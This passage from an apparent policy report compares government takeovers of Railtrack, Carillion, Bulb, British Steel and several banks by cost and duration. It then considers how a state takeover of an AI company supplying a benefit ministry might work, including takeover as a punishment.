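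By the following March, the administrators had drawn about £1.8 billion in loans and fees, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002). Most of this was lending that they planned to refinance, not a final cost. Network Rail, a new company without shareholders, took over in October 2002 with a government grant of £300 million. The government had earlier told Railtrack that it would support the railway but not the company's shareholders. Even so, the shareholders eventually received roughly £2.50 a share, not much less than the last traded price of £2.80.

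Carillion built roads, built and cleaned hospitals, served school meals and maintained prisons. It went into liquidation on 15 January 2018 under ordinary insolvency law, but officials had been preparing for six months. They began ten days after the company's first profit warning, Civil Service World reports. The government paid Carillion's staff so that public services could continue, and the liquidator transferred most of the contracts to other companies within about seven months.

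The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* estimated the cost to taxpayers at £148 million. Highways Magazine reports that this excludes private creditors' losses and about £2.6 billion of pension liabilities. More than 2,300 people lost their jobs. Work stopped on two large hospitals, which opened roughly five or more years late. A new contractor can take over hospital cleaning the next morning, but it has to check the previous contractor's work before it can safely finish a building.

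Carillion's importance seems to have made officials cautious before it failed. They considered rating it "high risk" after its last profit warning, but The Construction Index reports that the company persuaded them that doing so would make them complicit in its collapse. The government also kept awarding it contracts after its first profit warning. Officials were lenient towards a financially weak supplier rather than a criminal one, but a minister worried about benefit payments might accept the same argument from a company that had broken the law.

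Bulb supplied gas and electricity to about 1.5 million British households until it failed in November 2021, after wholesale prices rose above what the regulator let suppliers charge. The regulator usually moves a failed supplier's customers to another company, but Bulb had too many, and its rivals were also losing money on each new customer. The government instead used a special administration regime for energy suppliers for the first time, and had provided £3.02 billion by January 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023).

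Bulb's customers kept their supply, and its rival Octopus bought the business after 13 months. In 2022 official forecasters expected the rescue to cost £6.5 billion, but energy prices fell and Octopus agreed to repay nearly £3 billion. NotLtd's *Octopus Energy to Repay £3bn Taxpayer Support for Bulb Rescue* quotes an official's letter predicting that more than 99% of the money would be recovered, and puts the remaining cost at about £6.1 million. According to the letter, the final figure would not be settled until the administration ended in 2025. The government planned to recover any shortfall through energy bills. The low cost owed a good deal to luck, because the state would also have had to pay if gas prices had kept rising.

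### British Steel

The British government took control of British Steel in April 2025 without waiting for it to become insolvent. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing £700,000 a day and planned to close Britain's last two working blast furnaces. A blast furnace that cools down is costly and difficult to restart. On 31 March officials learned that the company was cancelling or diverting raw material orders, so the furnaces could have gone cold before anyone had decided their future.

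The business department had no budget or legal power to step in. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed an Act that let ministers give British Steel instructions. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) describes how the government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. Two weeks later, the plant was within a day of falling below its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. Supplies then recovered and both furnaces stayed lit, although production missed its target almost every week.

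The government found it easier to keep the British Steel plant open than to end its involvement. It had provided £555 million by 18 June 2026 and was still spending £1.3 million a day that September, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). The National Audit Office warned that the total could exceed £1.5 billion in 2028. Officials had estimated that closure would cost the local economy up to £802 million in lost output over five years. The rescue could therefore cost more than the lost output it prevented, though that estimate leaves out the value of making railway track and other steel in Britain.

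On 16 July 2026, after 15 months, the government nationalised the company. An independent valuer will decide what Jingye receives, which a minister told Parliament "could be nil", according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). Jingye says in a statement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, that the government refused reasonable compensation on the grounds that the company had "no value". Jingye has begun a claim.

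British Steel had also been through an earlier official takeover, after it became insolvent in 2019. The state paid £604 million to keep it running until Jingye bought it in 2020, reportedly for £50 million to £70 million. The sale ended that takeover but did not make the steelworks profitable.

### What the cheaper takeovers had in common

| Company | Preparation | Time until a new owner took over | Cost to the state |
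|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular | Resolution law in force | One night | None |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Law in force, but officials used an exception | About two weeks | None, because other banks paid |
| Credit Suisse | Plan ready, but officials set it aside | Agreed in one weekend | None so far, with lawsuits continuing |
| Railtrack | Special law in force | 12 months | A £300 million grant, besides temporary loans |
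| Carillion | Six months of planning | About seven months for most contracts | About £148 million |
| Bulb | Special law in force but never used | 13 months | About £6 million on a late estimate |
| British Steel | Act passed in one day | 15 months, then nationalisation | £555 million by June 2026 |

How long the state had to stay involved depended mostly on whether there was a buyer. Buyers came forward quickly when they could fit what they bought into their own business. One bank can take over another's deposits, for example, and Octopus could supply electricity to Bulb's customers through the same wires. It also mattered whether the business could cover its costs after the immediate crisis, which Bulb could do but British Steel could not.

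Planning seems to have helped keep Carillion's services running, but it does not explain every outcome. The Credit Suisse merger was quick even though officials had abandoned their plan, and Bulb's administration was slow despite a law Parliament had passed years earlier. Seven well-known cases are also too few to separate the effect of planning from the effect of having a buyer. The clearest advantage of a law passed in advance may be that investors find it harder to challenge afterwards.

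### How an AI company would compare

In normal times, an AI company would probably find a buyer among its rivals, but it might not in a crash that left every AI company short of money. For much the same reason, Bulb's rivals did not want its customers.

An AI company's services are only partly standard. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters would notice little change if a new owner ran the same model. But the benefit ministry's payments depend on one particular model and would be safe only until the new owner retired it, so the ministry should insist that any sale include a promise to keep that model running for at least nine months.

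Regulators have neither a resolution law nor living wills for AI companies, and this lack of preparation is the largest gap. Banco Popular's authorities could act in one night because they already had the power to do so. Parliament legislated quickly for British Steel, but waiting to pass a law until it is needed might not work for an AI company, because a model's weights, unlike blast furnaces, could be moved abroad before Parliament had finished debating. An owner who expected a takeover could also cancel the company's computing contracts, much as British Steel's orders of raw materials were disappearing before the Act passed.

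AI companies' staff may also be harder to keep than Scunthorpe's, where employees told the National Audit Office that several generations of one family had often worked at the plant. Few of those employees could have found similar work nearby, whereas AI engineers could.

The credibility of the threat would then depend on how long the takeover lasted. In the earlier example, running the benefit ministry's supplier cost up to $80 million a month, and punishing it was worth $1 billion (B), so at that top rate the government could afford a takeover of twelve and a half months. A takeover as long as Railtrack's twelve months would fall just within that limit, but one as long as Bulb's thirteen would exceed it unless the buyer repaid some of the money, as Octopus did. A takeover lasting fifteen months, as long as British Steel took to reach nationalisation, would cost $1.2 billion.

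A government takeover of an AI company today would probably look more like the takeover of British Steel, which had a hurried law and no agreed end, than that of Banco Popular. A country that prepared the law in advance, tested a handover and kept a list of possible buyers could do much better.

### Takeover as a punishment

None of these governments took over a company to punish it for an offence. Nearly all the cases began because the company could not pay its debts or was about to run out of cash. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, but its customers were leaving.

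Railtrack is the closest example of a company losing its business for bad conduct. In October 2000 a cracked rail on its network derailed a train at Hatfield, killing four people. The transport secretary, Stephen Byers, later told Parliament that the company had failed to maintain the railway safely (Hansard, 2002). But Railtrack stayed in charge for a year after the crash, and a court removed its directors because the company was running out of money.

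British Steel is better evidence that a government can take control from an unwilling owner, since Jingye still owned the company and had its own plans for it. But Jingye had not broken the law by proposing to close a plant that lost money. British Steel's shares may also be worth nothing, so the government could take control without much fear of having to pay much compensation. The owners of a valuable company such as the benefit ministry's supplier could pay for years of litigation, and they would have far more to gain from it than the shareholders of a bankrupt bank.
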